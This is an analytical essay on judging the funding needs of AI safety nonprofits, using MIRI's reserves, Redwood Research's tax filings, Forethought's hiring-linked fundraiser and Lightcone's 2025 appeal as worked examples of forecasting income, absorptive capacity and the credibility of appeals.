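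MIRI has tended to spend a little more than it forecasts. MIRI (2024) projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024 and between $6.5 million and $7 million for 2025. Audited expenses for 2024 were $6.5 million, and spending in 2025 was about $7.1 million. If MIRI exceeded its 2026 forecast by as much as it did in 2024, it would spend about $9.3 million, and $10 million would last 13 months.

A year earlier, MIRI had used its two-year target to argue against its own need for funds. It had planned a fundraiser for late 2024 but called it off after finding that it had just over two years of reserves, partly because its investments had done well. It told supporters that it did not urgently need funds, and a staff member added in the comments that donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper appeal. Because MIRI applied the target even when doing so cost it donations, the target deserves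 more trust when it shows a shortfall.

The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, 57% of its target. Individual donors gave $1.8 million, much of it in the last week of the year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, matched the first $1.6 million.

MIRI then expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but it didn't have to. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January to complete the fundraiser's goal. Soon afterward Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, gave $10 million. MIRI says the fundraiser and the new donations roughly tripled its reserves. Adding both to the $10 million it expected to hold gives $26.3 million, more than three years of spending at $8 million a year.

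### Could a donor have seen it coming?

MIRI's target assumed no income in 2026 or 2027. A cautious organization may plan that way, but a donor estimating the real gap should forecast what others will give. Such forecasts usually start with past income. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists MIRI's contributions, to the nearest $0.1 million, as follows.

| Year | Contributions |
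|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5 million |
| 2020 | $7.6 million |
| 2021 | $25.8 million |
| 2022 | $1.6 million |
| 2023 | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $0.6 million |

The anonymous investor and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave more than three-quarters of the 2021 total, with Buterin giving $4.4 million. The investor's entire gift counts as 2021 income, although MIRI could spend only $2.5 million of it that year.

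A donor could draw very different forecasts from these six numbers.

| Forecast of the next year's gifts | Amount | What is left of the $6 million gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same as 2024 | $0.6 million | $5.4 million |
| Average of 2022 to 2024 | $1.1 million | $4.9 million |
| Median of 2019 to 2024 | $3.1 million | $2.9 million |
| Average of 2019 to 2024 | $6.9 million | None |

MIRI's revenue in recent years understates what it could raise, because it ran no fundraisers in those years and spent only $22,430 on fundraising in 2024. The six-year average relies on one extraordinary year. All of these rules forecast far less than the $16.3 million MIRI received between December 2025 and early 2026.

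Some evidence suggested that MIRI might receive a large gift. Moskovitz's money had supported MIRI before, through Open Philanthropy, which recommended a two-year grant of $2.65 million in 2019 and another of about $7.7 million in 2020. A book by two of MIRI's leaders had just become a bestseller. In a comment on the EA Forum copy of MIRI's (2025) appeal, an employee said, as a personal view, that MIRI seemed to have allies who would fund specific projects if it fell short and made a good case.

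Other evidence suggested that MIRI might struggle to raise money. The earlier grants had paid for alignment research, which MIRI had largely given up, and MIRI told donors that it didn't know how many of its past funders would support public campaigning. Its contributions had fallen three years in a row. Cryptocurrency prices were down in late 2025, which may have reduced giving from some of its largest donors from boom years.

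In December, a sensible donor might have put the chance of a gift of several million dollars arriving within a few months at one in five, or perhaps one in three. Nobody had good grounds for thinking it likely, and the fact that it came doesn't show that a low estimate was wrong.

Averages are misleading when income comes in such large amounts. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will give $10 million, and otherwise expects nothing. The average is $2 million, and subtracting it from $6 million leaves a gap of $4 million. But the actual gap will be zero if the large gift arrives and $6 million if it doesn't. It is better for the donor to estimate an 80% chance that the money will be needed, and to discount the value of a donation by about a fifth. GiveWell's execution levels use the same idea.

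Forecasts also have to allow for the way donors respond to each other. The anonymous donor offered to complete the fundraiser's goal, so a better result in December might have led to a smaller gift in January. Part of a late December donation may then have saved that person money instead of adding to MIRI's reserves. (Whether a gift displaces a large funder's grant is a separate question.)

A donor can forecast an organization's income by sorting the possible sources by how certain they are. Signed grants with payment dates count in full. Renewals the organization expects count at a percentage of their value, which should be lower if its work has changed since the last grant, as MIRI's had. Small regular donations are usually the easiest to predict from past years. Unsolicited large gifts are best treated as a separate scenario with a rough probability. Even modest regular income would have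 made MIRI's reserves last longer. With $1.1 million a year in contributions and the $0.6 million its investments paid in dividends and interest in 2024, MIRI would have drawn down its reserves by $6.3 million a year instead of $8 million, and $10 million would have lasted 19 months.

### Redwood Research's income of $22,060

Redwood Research studies the risk that powerful AI systems will act against human interests, and develops techniques for controlling them. It reported revenue of $22,060 and expenses of $2,922,498 for 2024, according to ProPublica's copy of its Form 990 data. Its revenue the year before was $10.0 million.

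*Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), from the newsletter Inside the Black Box, took the drop as a sign of fragility. Redwood does depend on a few large grants, so its revenue can almost disappear in a given year, but low income in one year does not show that an organization is short of money. Redwood received $13.9 million in 2021, its first year, and spent only $2.3 million of it. One of its later grants from Open Philanthropy was $10.7 million, meant to last 18 months. With grants of that size and length, a year with almost no new income is unsurprising.

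Redwood ended 2024 with $6.1 million in cash and savings, according to Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit tax data. Redwood owed $63,221, and donors had restricted none of its net assets. At its 2024 rate of spending, the cash would have lasted 25 months.

That rate was itself too high, because the $2.9 million of expenses included $679,955 that Redwood transferred to Constellation, which runs a shared office for AI safety and related organizations. Good Ventures' *Constellation* described the office in May 2023 as a project of Redwood, and it has since become a separate entity. Of the transfer, $250,000 was a grant and the rest was the value of building improvements. Excluding the transfer, Redwood spent $2.2 million on its own work, and at that rate its cash would have lasted 32 months.

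The split also makes it harder to compare Redwood's spending with earlier years. Its expenses fell by 77% between 2023 and 2024. Some of the fall must be due to Constellation's departure, and some is due to a smaller research team, since the 2023 return lists four technical staff who left that year. The tax data do not show how much each contributed.

Redwood's expenses exceeded its income by $2.9 million, but its net assets fell by only $1.8 million. The $1.1 million difference comes from an entry labeled as an adjustment between two accounting methods, which is hard to interpret. Redwood reported no independent audit for the year, so a donor who wanted to understand the entry would have had to ask Redwood about it.

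In November 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36.6 million, more than twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024, though a grant that large presumably also pays for expansion. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* gives the figure in grant records as $36,566,000, and Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported it as $36 million.

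Anyone who relied on Redwood's tax returns that December would have badly misjudged its finances. The latest available return showed almost no income, although Redwood had just won one of the larger grants in the field. Its return for 2025 was not due until May 2026, or November with an extension. A short email asking Redwood what grants it had received since the last return would have been more informative than the return itself.

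### How large should reserves be?

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, sets no single correct level of reserves and expects trustees to choose one and explain it. In the United States, the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, a private body that rates charities, has traditionally objected only when a charity's available unrestricted assets exceed three times its annual spending. MIRI's target of two years is within that limit. After the gifts of early 2026, its reserves were close to the limit, at a little over three years of its median budget.

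The case for large reserves is stronger in AI safety than in most fields because much of the money comes from a few sources. A charity with 50,000 small donors can predict next year's income fairly well. Redwood got at least 93% of its revenue from contributions in each year from 2021 to 2023, much of it through a handful of grants. If one funder changes its priorities, an organization like Redwood may need a year or more to find another, and its best researchers may leave in the meantime.

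From 2022 to 2024, MIRI received $3.4 million in contributions and spent $18.7 million. It covered the difference with money from 2021 and earlier and with investment returns. During those years it decided that its technical research was going too slowly to prevent disaster and began to replace it with policy work and public campaigning. With only a year's money in reserve, MIRI would have had to persuade donors to support the new strategy before it had hired the people to carry it out.

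Whether that was good depends partly on what one thinks of the new strategy. Reserves let MIRI change its strategy without asking anyone, but they can also let an organization persist with a bad one. Donors who decide each year whether to renew their support can regularly ask what their money achieved. One commenter on MIRI's 2024 update complained that a review of the year contained hardly any details of what MIRI had done. The complaint posed little risk to MIRI's funding, since it wasn't asking for much money. A year later, when it was asking for a lot, another commenter requested a list of its outputs and budgets for the last several years. An employee replied that MIRI preferred donors who would fund varied experiments without a detailed justification of each.

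Large reserves also delay the good that money can do. MIRI needed little or none of its $6 million fundraising target for its median plan in 2026. Another organization with three months of runway might have used the same money at once. The delay matters more to people who expect dangerous AI soon. MIRI is among them, and said in its appeal that the next few years might be an especially important window. Someone who accepts this should be reluctant to leave money in the bank until late 2027.

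The delay is partly offset, though, because MIRI invests its reserves. They earned $1.4 million in 2024 (including unrealized gains), about a fifth of what MIRI spent that year. Money carried forward also reduces what MIRI must raise later, as Dalton and Cotton-Barratt argued about surpluses in general.

More important, reserves can change what an organization does now. MIRI said it didn't know whether it would hire one or two people for its communications team or many more, partly because of its budget. A director may hesitate to offer someone a permanent job with 15 months of runway but not with 24. If so, a gift can lead to a new hire even if it stays in the bank all year. A donor can test this by asking what the organization would do differently in the next six months if it had 24 months of reserves instead of 15. A list of specific jobs is a good answer. If the only answer is that everyone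 would feel safer, the gift would serve only as insurance against a shortfall, and the donor should ask how likely a shortfall is and how bad it would be.

An organization is more likely to run short of money when its reserves and its donors' wealth depend on the same markets. MIRI held most of its money in investments and had received much of its largest support from cryptocurrency. AI safety groups increasingly look to donors who own shares in AI companies, and TNW points out that a fall in those shares would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny of AI. An organization could lose part of its savings just as its donors decided to give less. Holding a year's spending in cash or short-term bonds would protect it from the loss of savings at little cost.

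Donors can also hold the reserve themselves. A donor could promise $500,000 to an organization that has 15 months of runway, to be paid only if the runway falls below nine months. If another large gift arrives first, as it did for MIRI, the donor can spend the money on something else. But the promise reassures a director only if the donor is sure to keep it, and donors' fortunes and opinions change. A written commitment helps, though many directors would still reasonably prefer a smaller sum in the bank.

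## Could the organization hire the people the money is meant for?

MIRI's hiring plans depended partly on its budget, but a bigger budget leads to more hires only if enough good people apply and accept offers. Research groups spend most of their money on pay, so a plan to spend another $1 million is mostly a plan to hire three or four people, and the money goes unspent until they start work.

Absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money an organization can spend in a period without a sharp fall in quality. The Against Malaria Foundation's depended on how many governments would agree to a distribution. A research group's depends on how many good candidates accept a job and how many newcomers its experienced staff can supervise. The smaller number sets the limit:

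absorptive capacity = the smaller of (acceptances, supervision places) × yearly cost per person

Suppose six good candidates would accept, but the group's managers have time for only three more people. At $250,000 a person, the group can use $750,000 well this year. It could spend $1.5 million by hiring all six, but then each would get half the guidance they need. The managers would probably also take time from existing staff, so work on the group's older projects would get worse.

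### Many applicants, few people to supervise them

The blogger Scott Alexander, commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), recalled asking why charities short of grantmakers did not hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for them. He was told that grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of experience.

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that technical groups were badly short of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, even if the group has money for more. Groups therefore look for people who can set their own direction from the start. They also rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust, because a hiring mistake would use up supervision they can't spare.

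Advertised jobs fit this account. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight organizations on June 17, 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. The sample is small, and organizations fill many senior jobs without advertising them.

More than ten hiring managers similarly said in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that they most wanted people who could lead work independently. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) adds that research managers are especially hard to find because they need management experience, strong interpersonal skills and some knowledge of the research. But 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser, drew on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, so its account overlaps with MATS's. MATS also describes its findings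 as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study.

Groups that plan to grow quickly often struggle to hire chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and recruiting leads too, according to *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review*. A vacancy in one of these roles can delay several research hires, because somebody has to run the hiring round, arrange the visas and set up the payroll. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* complains that people with little recruiting expertise often do the hiring, which makes groups slow, cautious and inclined to favor candidates they already know. If the commenter is right, some groups have more good candidates than they realize.

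AI companies compete for many of the same people and can offer them much higher salaries plus shares. In its 2025 hiring round, Forethought offered £130,000 to £150,000 to senior research fellows in the UK and £80,000 to £105,000 to research fellows, with some flexibility to pay more (Forethought's *(Senior) Research Fellow*). Even high pay may not be enough. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has struggled to recruit enough researchers despite offering up to $503,000 a year, according to *AI Safety Sector Faces Severe Talent Shortage Despite $500,000 Salaries*. That source is a short, unsigned summary, and METR might have hired even fewer people at half the salary.

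### What a donor can check

| What to check | Sign that money is the limit | Sign that people are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Open roles | The group withdrew a role because it couldn't pay for it | A role with money behind it has been open for six months |
| Applicant pool | The group wants more of the finalists than it can afford | The group turned down every finalist |
| Offers made and accepted | Most people accept, and offers stop when the budget runs out | Most people decline, often for a job at an AI company |
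| Past growth | Headcount rose as planned after earlier donations | Money arrived but headcount stayed below the plan |
| Staff per manager | Managers have time for more people | One person already manages nearly everyone |
| Plans dropped for lack of money | The group can name a hire or project it gave up | The group says only that it could do more |

Donors can usually find an organization's open roles and headcount online, but they have to ask for other information about hiring. A job advertisement alone is ambiguous, since a growing group and a group that can't find anyone will both have one. Figures from the last hiring round are more useful. A director may reasonably refuse to name candidates but can still say, for example, that the group wanted to hire five people, made three offers and had two acceptances.

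Nearly every appeal describes the applicants as impressive, so a donor learns little from that description. It is more informative if the director can say which applicants would get an offer only with the donation.

### Forethought's 2025 fundraiser

Forethought started with four co-founders, including its director, Max Dalton, who had written about returns functions in 2017. When it asked for donations in late 2025, it was still assessing candidates from a hiring round that had closed to applications on November 2. It expected to hire at least three researchers, and possibly more, depending partly on funding (Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025)).

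Forethought had enough money to cover its baseline budget until mid-December 2026. It asked for $2.4 million to continue that budget to June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well, so $1.5 million of the larger request was for expansion. The baseline budget for 2026 was $4.1 million for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, and the expansion budget was $5.1 million for 16.02.

| Part of the request | Amount | What it buys |
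|---|---|---|
| Baseline budget from mid-December 2026 to June 2027 | $2.4 million | About six and a half months of runway |
| Difference between the two budgets in 2026 | $1.0 million | About three more staff and a larger program budget |
| The same difference for half of 2027 | $0.5 million | Another six months of the same |
| Total | $3.9 million | |

About 60% of Forethought's request would extend its runway without adding staff. The figures are consistent with its budget. At $4.1 million a year, six and a half months costs $2.2 million. Forethought based its figure on its spending rate at the end of 2026, when it presumably expected to have more staff than its average for the year.

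The expansion adds 3.09 full-time staff for $1.0 million, or about $324,000 each. The average cost per person in the baseline budget is almost the same, at $317,000. Both figures are far above the advertised salaries, partly because they include offices, benefits and programs. Forethought said extra money would also go to fellowships and events, so the $1.5 million would not necessarily all pay for researchers.

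Forethought could also have started expanding without new donations. It had about $3.9 million, enough to cover eleven and a half months of its baseline budget. At the expansion budget's $425,000 a month, that money would last until early October 2026. Forethought had to decide whether to offer people permanent jobs with about nine months of cash in the bank.

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, made a grant to Forethought from a budget he had to give away through the funding platform Manifund. In a comment on Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition*, he wrote that the grant would add runway and make Forethought more comfortable growing quickly, but was not "critical or deeply counterfactual". He gave anyway, partly because he thought donors shouldn't always insist on being the last resort, and partly because he had found nothing better to fund.

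Forethought's recent income was another reason to doubt the size of the gap. It had raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months, and raising that much again would have more than covered the full $3.9 million. But after asking grantmakers, Nanda thought large donors were unlikely to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy endorsed Forethought but could not fund it directly.

### What happened next

Forethought's public pages give no total for the fundraiser, but Forethought probably received a good deal more money. By July 2026 it had 15 staff and was advertising a permanent operations job (Forethought's *Operations Associate / Manager*). It planned to make offers in early October and was preparing to pilot a program to help people found new projects. These plans would have been odd if its money was going to run out in December. In June, though, it was still asking for donations to expand its research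 team (Forethought's *Donate*).

In November 2026 Forethought listed 14 staff on its website (Forethought's *About us*). Nine were researchers, and five of those had the title of research fellow, one of the two titles Forethought had advertised. A research fellow who joined the discussion of *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe* had arrived just before the hiring round, so the round probably accounts for at most four of the five. Another of the five, Linch Zhang, was still a visiting scholar in May (Forethought's *Linch Zhang*).

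At least two researchers had left. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher there in April, was no longer on the list, and Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord* (2026), described Avi Parrack as a former researcher. Donors who want to pay for growth should look at the change in headcount as well as the number of hires, because the baseline budget already includes the salaries of replacements.

Forethought's staff of 14 is closer to the 12.93 in its baseline plan than to the 16.02 in its expansion plan. The comparison is rough, because some of the 14 may work part-time and the budget figures may be averages for the year. But a donor who gave toward the expansion can't find three extra people on the payroll. The donation may have let Forethought make offers with more confidence, or it may have gone into reserves.

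Supervision may have been part of the difficulty. Forethought told applicants that Dalton would manage them and meet each of them weekly. Spending two hours a week on each of nine researchers would take him 18 hours, nearly half an ordinary working week, and he also had to run the organization. Senior research fellows might lead small teams, which would help. A donor in December 2025 could have asked who would manage the seventh, eighth and ninth researchers.

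By August 2026, the only job with a deadline on Forethought's *Careers* page was the operations role, although researchers could still send an expression of interest. A donation that month would probably not have led to a research hire soon, unless an exceptional candidate wrote in.

### From job offers to funding levels

A funder deciding in the middle of a hiring round doesn't know how many people will accept. GiveWell's execution levels can account for this uncertainty, since they correspond to 50%, 20% and 5% chances of running short of money. Suppose a group makes eight offers, each person has a one-in-two chance of accepting, and each hire costs $250,000 for the year.

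The eight people can accept or decline in 2⁸ = 256 equally likely ways. In 163 of these, four or fewer accept, so money for four hires is enough 64% of the time. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Hires the group can pay for | Cost | Chance that this is enough | Chance that the last of these salaries is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $750,000 | 36% | 86% |
| 4 | $1,000,000 | 64% | 64% |
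| 5 | $1,250,000 | 86% | 36% |
| 6 | $1,500,000 | 96% | 14% |
| 7 | $1,750,000 | 99.6% | 4% |

The organization would need funding for four hires to cover everyone it could hire in at least 50% of outcomes, five hires for at least 80%, and six for at least 95%. At $250,000 per hire, Execution Level 1 is $1.0 million, Level 2 is $1.25 million and Level 3 is $1.5 million.

The group will hire four people on average, but it could still use more than $1.0 million, because more than four people accept offers about a third of the time. Going from $1.0 million to $1.5 million has a much smaller effect than the first $1.0 million, adding about half a hire on average. If only four people accept, the extra $500,000 goes into reserves, where it may be useful later.

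This calculation assumes that the candidates decide independently. In practice, they may all be waiting to hear from the same AI company, or may all think the salary is too low. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and each candidate accepts with probability three-quarters in a good year and one-quarter in a bad one. The average is still four hires, but money for five now falls short 34% of the time and money for six 18% of the time. Level 2 therefore rises to $1.5 million and Level 3 to $1.75 million.

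The higher levels are irrelevant if the group's managers can supervise only four new people. The group should then stop at four hires, however many candidates would accept, and its absorptive capacity is $1.0 million. It could make four offers and approach the next candidate whenever someone declines. That would keep the cost predictable, but candidates further down the list might take other jobs while they waited.

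A donor can also promise money for each hire. Instead of giving Forethought $1 million in December 2025, a donor might have promised about $325,000 for each of up to three researchers it hired beyond the first three. The donor would have kept whatever Forethought did not need, and Forethought could have made the extra offers without risking its baseline budget. The promise would have covered only the first year, so Forethought would have had to raise the money for the second.

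### Spending on computing instead of staff

AI agents give research groups a way to spend money without hiring anyone. In its 2026 advertisement for an operations job, Forethought said it might need "a radically greater budget than now" for computing power to automate research. Forethought is also very interested in automating macrostrategy, the study of which big questions about the future matter most (*Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*). A group can buy computing power in an afternoon, without a work trial or a visa, and can stop paying if the results are poor.

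People still have to choose the questions and judge the answers. The people MATS interviewed reported that experienced engineers got far more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code. The interviewees expected groups to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. AI agents have improved a lot since those interviews, so the change may come sooner. But most groups already had plenty of junior applicants. If agents mainly do work that junior staff would have done, a larger computing budget could leave the scarce senior people with more to check.

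How much computing a group can use well also depends on its subject. In Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, James Tillman argued that some AI models now keep producing better results as users spend more computing on a task, far beyond the most they used per task in training. He thought the gains would probably continue further in fields such as mathematics, where partial progress is easy to recognize. By that reasoning, a group that tests software for security flaws could make good use of a large computing budget today, while one that writes about the long-term future would run out of good uses sooner.

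A donor can test a request for computing money much like a request for salaries. The group should be able to say what it spent last quarter, which work it stopped because the budget ran out, and who checked the results. If nobody had time to read them, a bigger computing budget won't help much.

### Can money buy more capacity?

Donations can help an AI safety group even if hiring limits it, because money can raise that limit. GiveWell called this kind of money "capacity-relevant" when it ranked charities' funding gaps.

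Raising pay is the most direct way to hire more people, but it can cost much more than the new salaries. Suppose a group pays each of its 12 staff $200,000 and could hire two more people by offering $240,000. The two new salaries come to $480,000 a year. If the group also raises everyone else's pay to match, that adds another $480,000, so each extra hire costs $480,000 a year. The raise may also keep people who would otherwise have left, which would justify some of the cost. If the new hires come from other AI safety groups, the field gains less than the group does.

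Operations staff are cheaper than researchers. Forethought advertised its second operations post at £75,000 to £100,000 in Oxford, less than it pays a senior research fellow. The job covers payroll, immigration paperwork, IT and the office. Filling it adds no research directly, but can free up time for the people who would recruit and manage new researchers.

Money can also help a group find and test candidates. Forethought offered £10,000 to anyone who recommended a successful senior research fellow it would not otherwise have found. It also invited researchers to visit for three to 12 months, which lets both sides assess each other at length before a permanent offer. Zhang came as a visitor, as did Tamera Lanham, who had worked on Anthropic's alignment team (Forethought's *Tamera Lanham*). Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted four-week work trials, which would let programs assess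 four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

MATS can use a donation to train more junior researchers within months, but a research manager may need several years of experience. In the meantime, the extra juniors make the shortage of managers worse. A donor who expects dangerous AI within two or three years will get little from training future managers. Paying an experienced manager from another field to learn about AI safety might be quicker, if an organization is willing to take the risk.

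The order of hiring also affects how much money a group can absorb. A group that can absorb only $750,000 this year may be able to absorb $2 million next year if one of its first hires is a research manager. If a group requests funding for six researchers and no one to manage them, the donor could offer to pay for a manager first.

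## How far can a donor believe a year-end appeal?

GiveWell reports that it almost never meets a charity that says it has enough money. The Aravind hospitals, which told GiveWell that their core program needed no donations, were an exception. Most directors sincerely believe they could do more good with a bigger budget, so a donor learns very little from hearing that an organization needs money.

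Organizations also compete with each other in their year-end appeals, the public requests for donations they make in November and December. Many ask the same people within a few weeks, and one that asks for little can look unambitious. Lightcone Infrastructure gets most of its donations from individuals, and it also runs Lightcone Commons, a new platform where funders compare applications and split the cost of grants. On the platform's website, Lightcone warns funders that applicants have reason to pitch themselves aggressively, and that outsiders often struggle to judge how much more money a group could use.

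### Which claims carry information?

A claim helps a donor if organizations that need money are more likely to make it than organizations that don't. Suppose a donor thinks half of the groups appealing each December need money and the other half are comfortable. If 99% of the needy groups and 95% of the comfortable ones call donations urgent, that word raises the donor's estimate of the chance that a group is needy from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose 60% of the needy groups and 10% of the comfortable ones name a sum below which they would close. Hearing that raises the estimate from 50% to 86%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a donor should give more weight to statements that a comfortable group would hesitate to make.

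A financially secure group has good reasons not to threaten closure. Its staff and job candidates will read the appeal too, and some of them will start looking for work elsewhere. If the group raises less than the amount it said it needed to stay open and carries on as before, donors may remember that the following year, but they can't tell whether the threat was real if the group raises the full amount.

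It also helps when an organization asks for separate sums for survival and growth, as Forethought did with its baseline and expansion budgets. In her 2026 appeal for Mox, the 40,000-square-foot venue she directs, Rachel Shu made a main request of $450,000 and said Mox could use up to $1.2 million. She wanted to run more events, improve the space and start new fellowships. A donor who reads the appeal after Mox has raised $450,000 knows that a further gift would mostly pay for growth.

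Donors can check an organization's spending forecast a year later if the organization publishes the forecast alongside its actual spending. Telling donors to hold back is more convincing, because the organization immediately gives up donations. MIRI did this in 2024, when it had met its reserve target.

People are often franker about other organizations than about their own. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote in a comment on the funding platform Manifund that the strongest argument against most donors there funding the research group Epoch AI was that large funders probably would. He added that evidence that they wouldn't would change his mind. Directors rarely volunteer this argument about their own groups, so it is worth asking their peers.

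### Lightcone's appeal of December 2025

In December 2025 Lightcone had less than a month of runway. It said it needed about $2 million for the next year and was aiming for $3 million. If it raised less than $1.4 million, it expected to shut down and start selling Lighthaven, its conference venue.

Lightcone also published what it had spent in 2025, after subtracting the venue's income.

| What donations paid for in 2025 | Amount | Expected again in 2026? |
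|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs beyond its income from events | $0.4 million | Yes |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million | Yes |
| Interest on Lighthaven's mortgage, deferred from 2024 | $1.0 million | No |
| Total | $3.1 million | $2.1 million |

The total was almost exactly what Lightcone had projected, and the two recurring items come to $2.1 million, so the request for about $2 million was in line with its recent costs. The request also included a little growth, since Lightcone said $2 million would probably cover at least one more major project and one or two hires as well.

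An accurate projection is weaker evidence of need than it looks, because a group that spends whatever it receives will always seem to have needed the money. Lightcone's donations in 2025 also came to about $3.1 million, so this concern could apply to it, but nearly a third of its spending was interest it already owed.

The closure threshold depended on Lightcone getting a loan. If donations reached only $1.4 million, it planned to mortgage a property it owned next to Lighthaven, worth around $1 million. It expected to pay about $70,000 a year in interest, lose another $30,000 to $50,000 in venue income, and spend a few weeks of staff time arranging the loan. If it borrowed only the missing $600,000, that interest would amount to a rate of nearly 12%. That is high, but Lightcone said commercial lenders dislike lending to nonprofits and had offered it bad rates.

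On this account, the last dollars needed to reach $1.4 million would keep Lightcone open, while the next $600,000 would mainly save it from an expensive loan. Lightcone was not entirely consistent about this. When a commenter asked why the fundraiser's progress bar had a mark at $1 million, which matched neither threshold, Lightcone answered that $1.4 million was not a particularly natural milestone and would still mean major cuts. In the appeal, Lightcone had mentioned the loan but no major cuts at that level. It had also said it might stay open below $1.4 million if it had firm enough promises of more money.

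The venue forecast was the shakiest part. Lighthaven took in about $3.2 million in 2025, including roughly $1.2 million from MATS, the training program. MATS was moving to its own space, but Lightcone still expected the venue's income to rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026. If it lost all of the MATS money, it would need $1.3 million to $1.4 million in new bookings to meet that forecast. Any shortfall would add to the amount it needed from donors.

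Lightcone had earned some trust here, because a year earlier it had forecast about $2.8 million from the venue and then beaten that by several hundred thousand dollars. It was also applying for an exemption from about $300,000 a year in property tax, which would refund the tax it paid while waiting. It told supporters they could help by booking the venue. Habryka guessed that for many weeks of 2026, a $100,000 booking would be worth as much to Lightcone as a $70,000 donation.

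### What happened to the thresholds

Lightcone had also asked for $3 million in late 2024, but the same figure meant something different then.

| | Late 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount it aimed to raise | $3 million | $3 million |
| Amount it said it needed for the year | About $3 million, including two years' mortgage interest | About $2 million |
| Closure threshold | $2 million (closure or very extensive cuts) | $1.4 million |
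| Amount raised | Just over $2.1 million by January 19, 2025, with $100,000 to $200,000 more expected | At least $1.46 million, and probably $1.6 million or more |

In 2024 the whole $3 million was for costs Lightcone expected to have anyway. In 2025 about $1 million of it was for expansion and a longer runway. A donor who compared only the headline figures would have missed this difference.

Lightcone ended the earlier fundraiser about $900,000 short and predicted "some difficulties". Its backup plan was again to borrow against the property next door. But in mid-2025 it received more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, paid the deferred interest and did not need the loan. Someone who gave in January 2025 to spare Lightcone that loan was funding something these two institutional funders later covered.

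The result of the second fundraiser is harder to establish. *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, Lightcone Infrastructure's page on the donation site Every.org, showed $1,457,155 toward a goal of $2 million in June 2026. By August, Lightcone's profile there showed $1,458,355. Habryka's Manifund page lists another $145,000 in gifts from around the end of 2025. Together these come to about $1.6 million, assuming no gift appears on both sites. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to add 12.5%, which would bring the total to about $1.8 million if the two sites don't already count it. Any gifts sent straight to Lightcone's bank account would add to that.

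Donations through Every.org alone took Lightcone past $1.4 million, but these figures don't show whether it reached $2 million. Lightcone stayed open and carried out one of the projects it had said it would probably pursue with more money, a system that lets funders coordinate and share costs. Lightcone Commons has already decided its first round of grants.

In both years Lightcone raised somewhat more than its threshold, so nobody learned whether it would have closed if it had fallen short. Two explanations fit the totals. Donors who believed the threshold may have lost interest once Lightcone was safe. One AI safety researcher who gave $3,000 in the earlier fundraiser wrote that giving beyond the roughly $3 million needed to avoid substantial downsizing was probably worse than some other opportunities. Alternatively, Lightcone may have set each threshold near the amount it thought it could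 raise.

In November 2026, Lightcone received a new $15,000 gift through Manifund. Donors considering a gift this December could first ask how the venue's income compared with the forecast and whether the tax exemption was granted. Lightcone Commons may also bring in income, since Lightcone keeps 3% of the grants that pass through it, or $300,000 for every $10 million.

### Is Lightcone too expensive?

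Lightcone reprinted some criticism in its 2025 appeal, including comments by a former donor who recommended against giving. It also reprinted comments by an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on earlier grants to Lightcone. He confirmed that Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, because Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had stopped funding Lightcone's area of work. This supported Lightcone's claim that a large funder would not fill the gap.

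The same grantmaker thought LessWrong had done a lot of good, but that its returns probably diminished more steeply than those of many other grantees, perhaps by three to ten times. He called that number "very made-up". Most of the evidence in the appeal, such as web traffic and surveys of people in the field, was about Lightcone's past results and was of little help in judging what the next dollar would achieve.

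Other critics objected to Lightcone's costs. During the 2024 appeal, one commenter calculated that it spent $1.4 million on six people, about $230,000 each, and suggested halving their pay. Lightcone put the average at around $190,000 and the median at about $160,000, and said it aimed to pay staff 70% of what they could earn in industry. Halving their pay would reduce that to 35%, and some would surely quit.

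In 2025 another commenter argued that a website of LessWrong's size could run on a tenth of the money, or even a hundredth. Lightcone replied that LessWrong is complex software with a large user base, and that an unmoderated forum running on standard software would not attract the same writers. Moderation is a real cost, since the number of new posts had more than tripled that year and many of them broke the site's rules on AI-written text. Other spending was more optional. For example, Lightcone spent about eight staff months, worth more than $125,000 at its average salary, reorganizing LessWrong's code. It said this choice was controversial among its own staff.

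The critics have a point that the $1.4 million threshold was the price of keeping this team at roughly its current scale. Habryka said that if Lightcone closed he would find a good home for LessWrong's content, but that he did not expect to be up for running the site on a much smaller budget. Another team might keep a plainer version of LessWrong online for much less, so a donor who cares only about the archive should put a lower value on preventing a shutdown.

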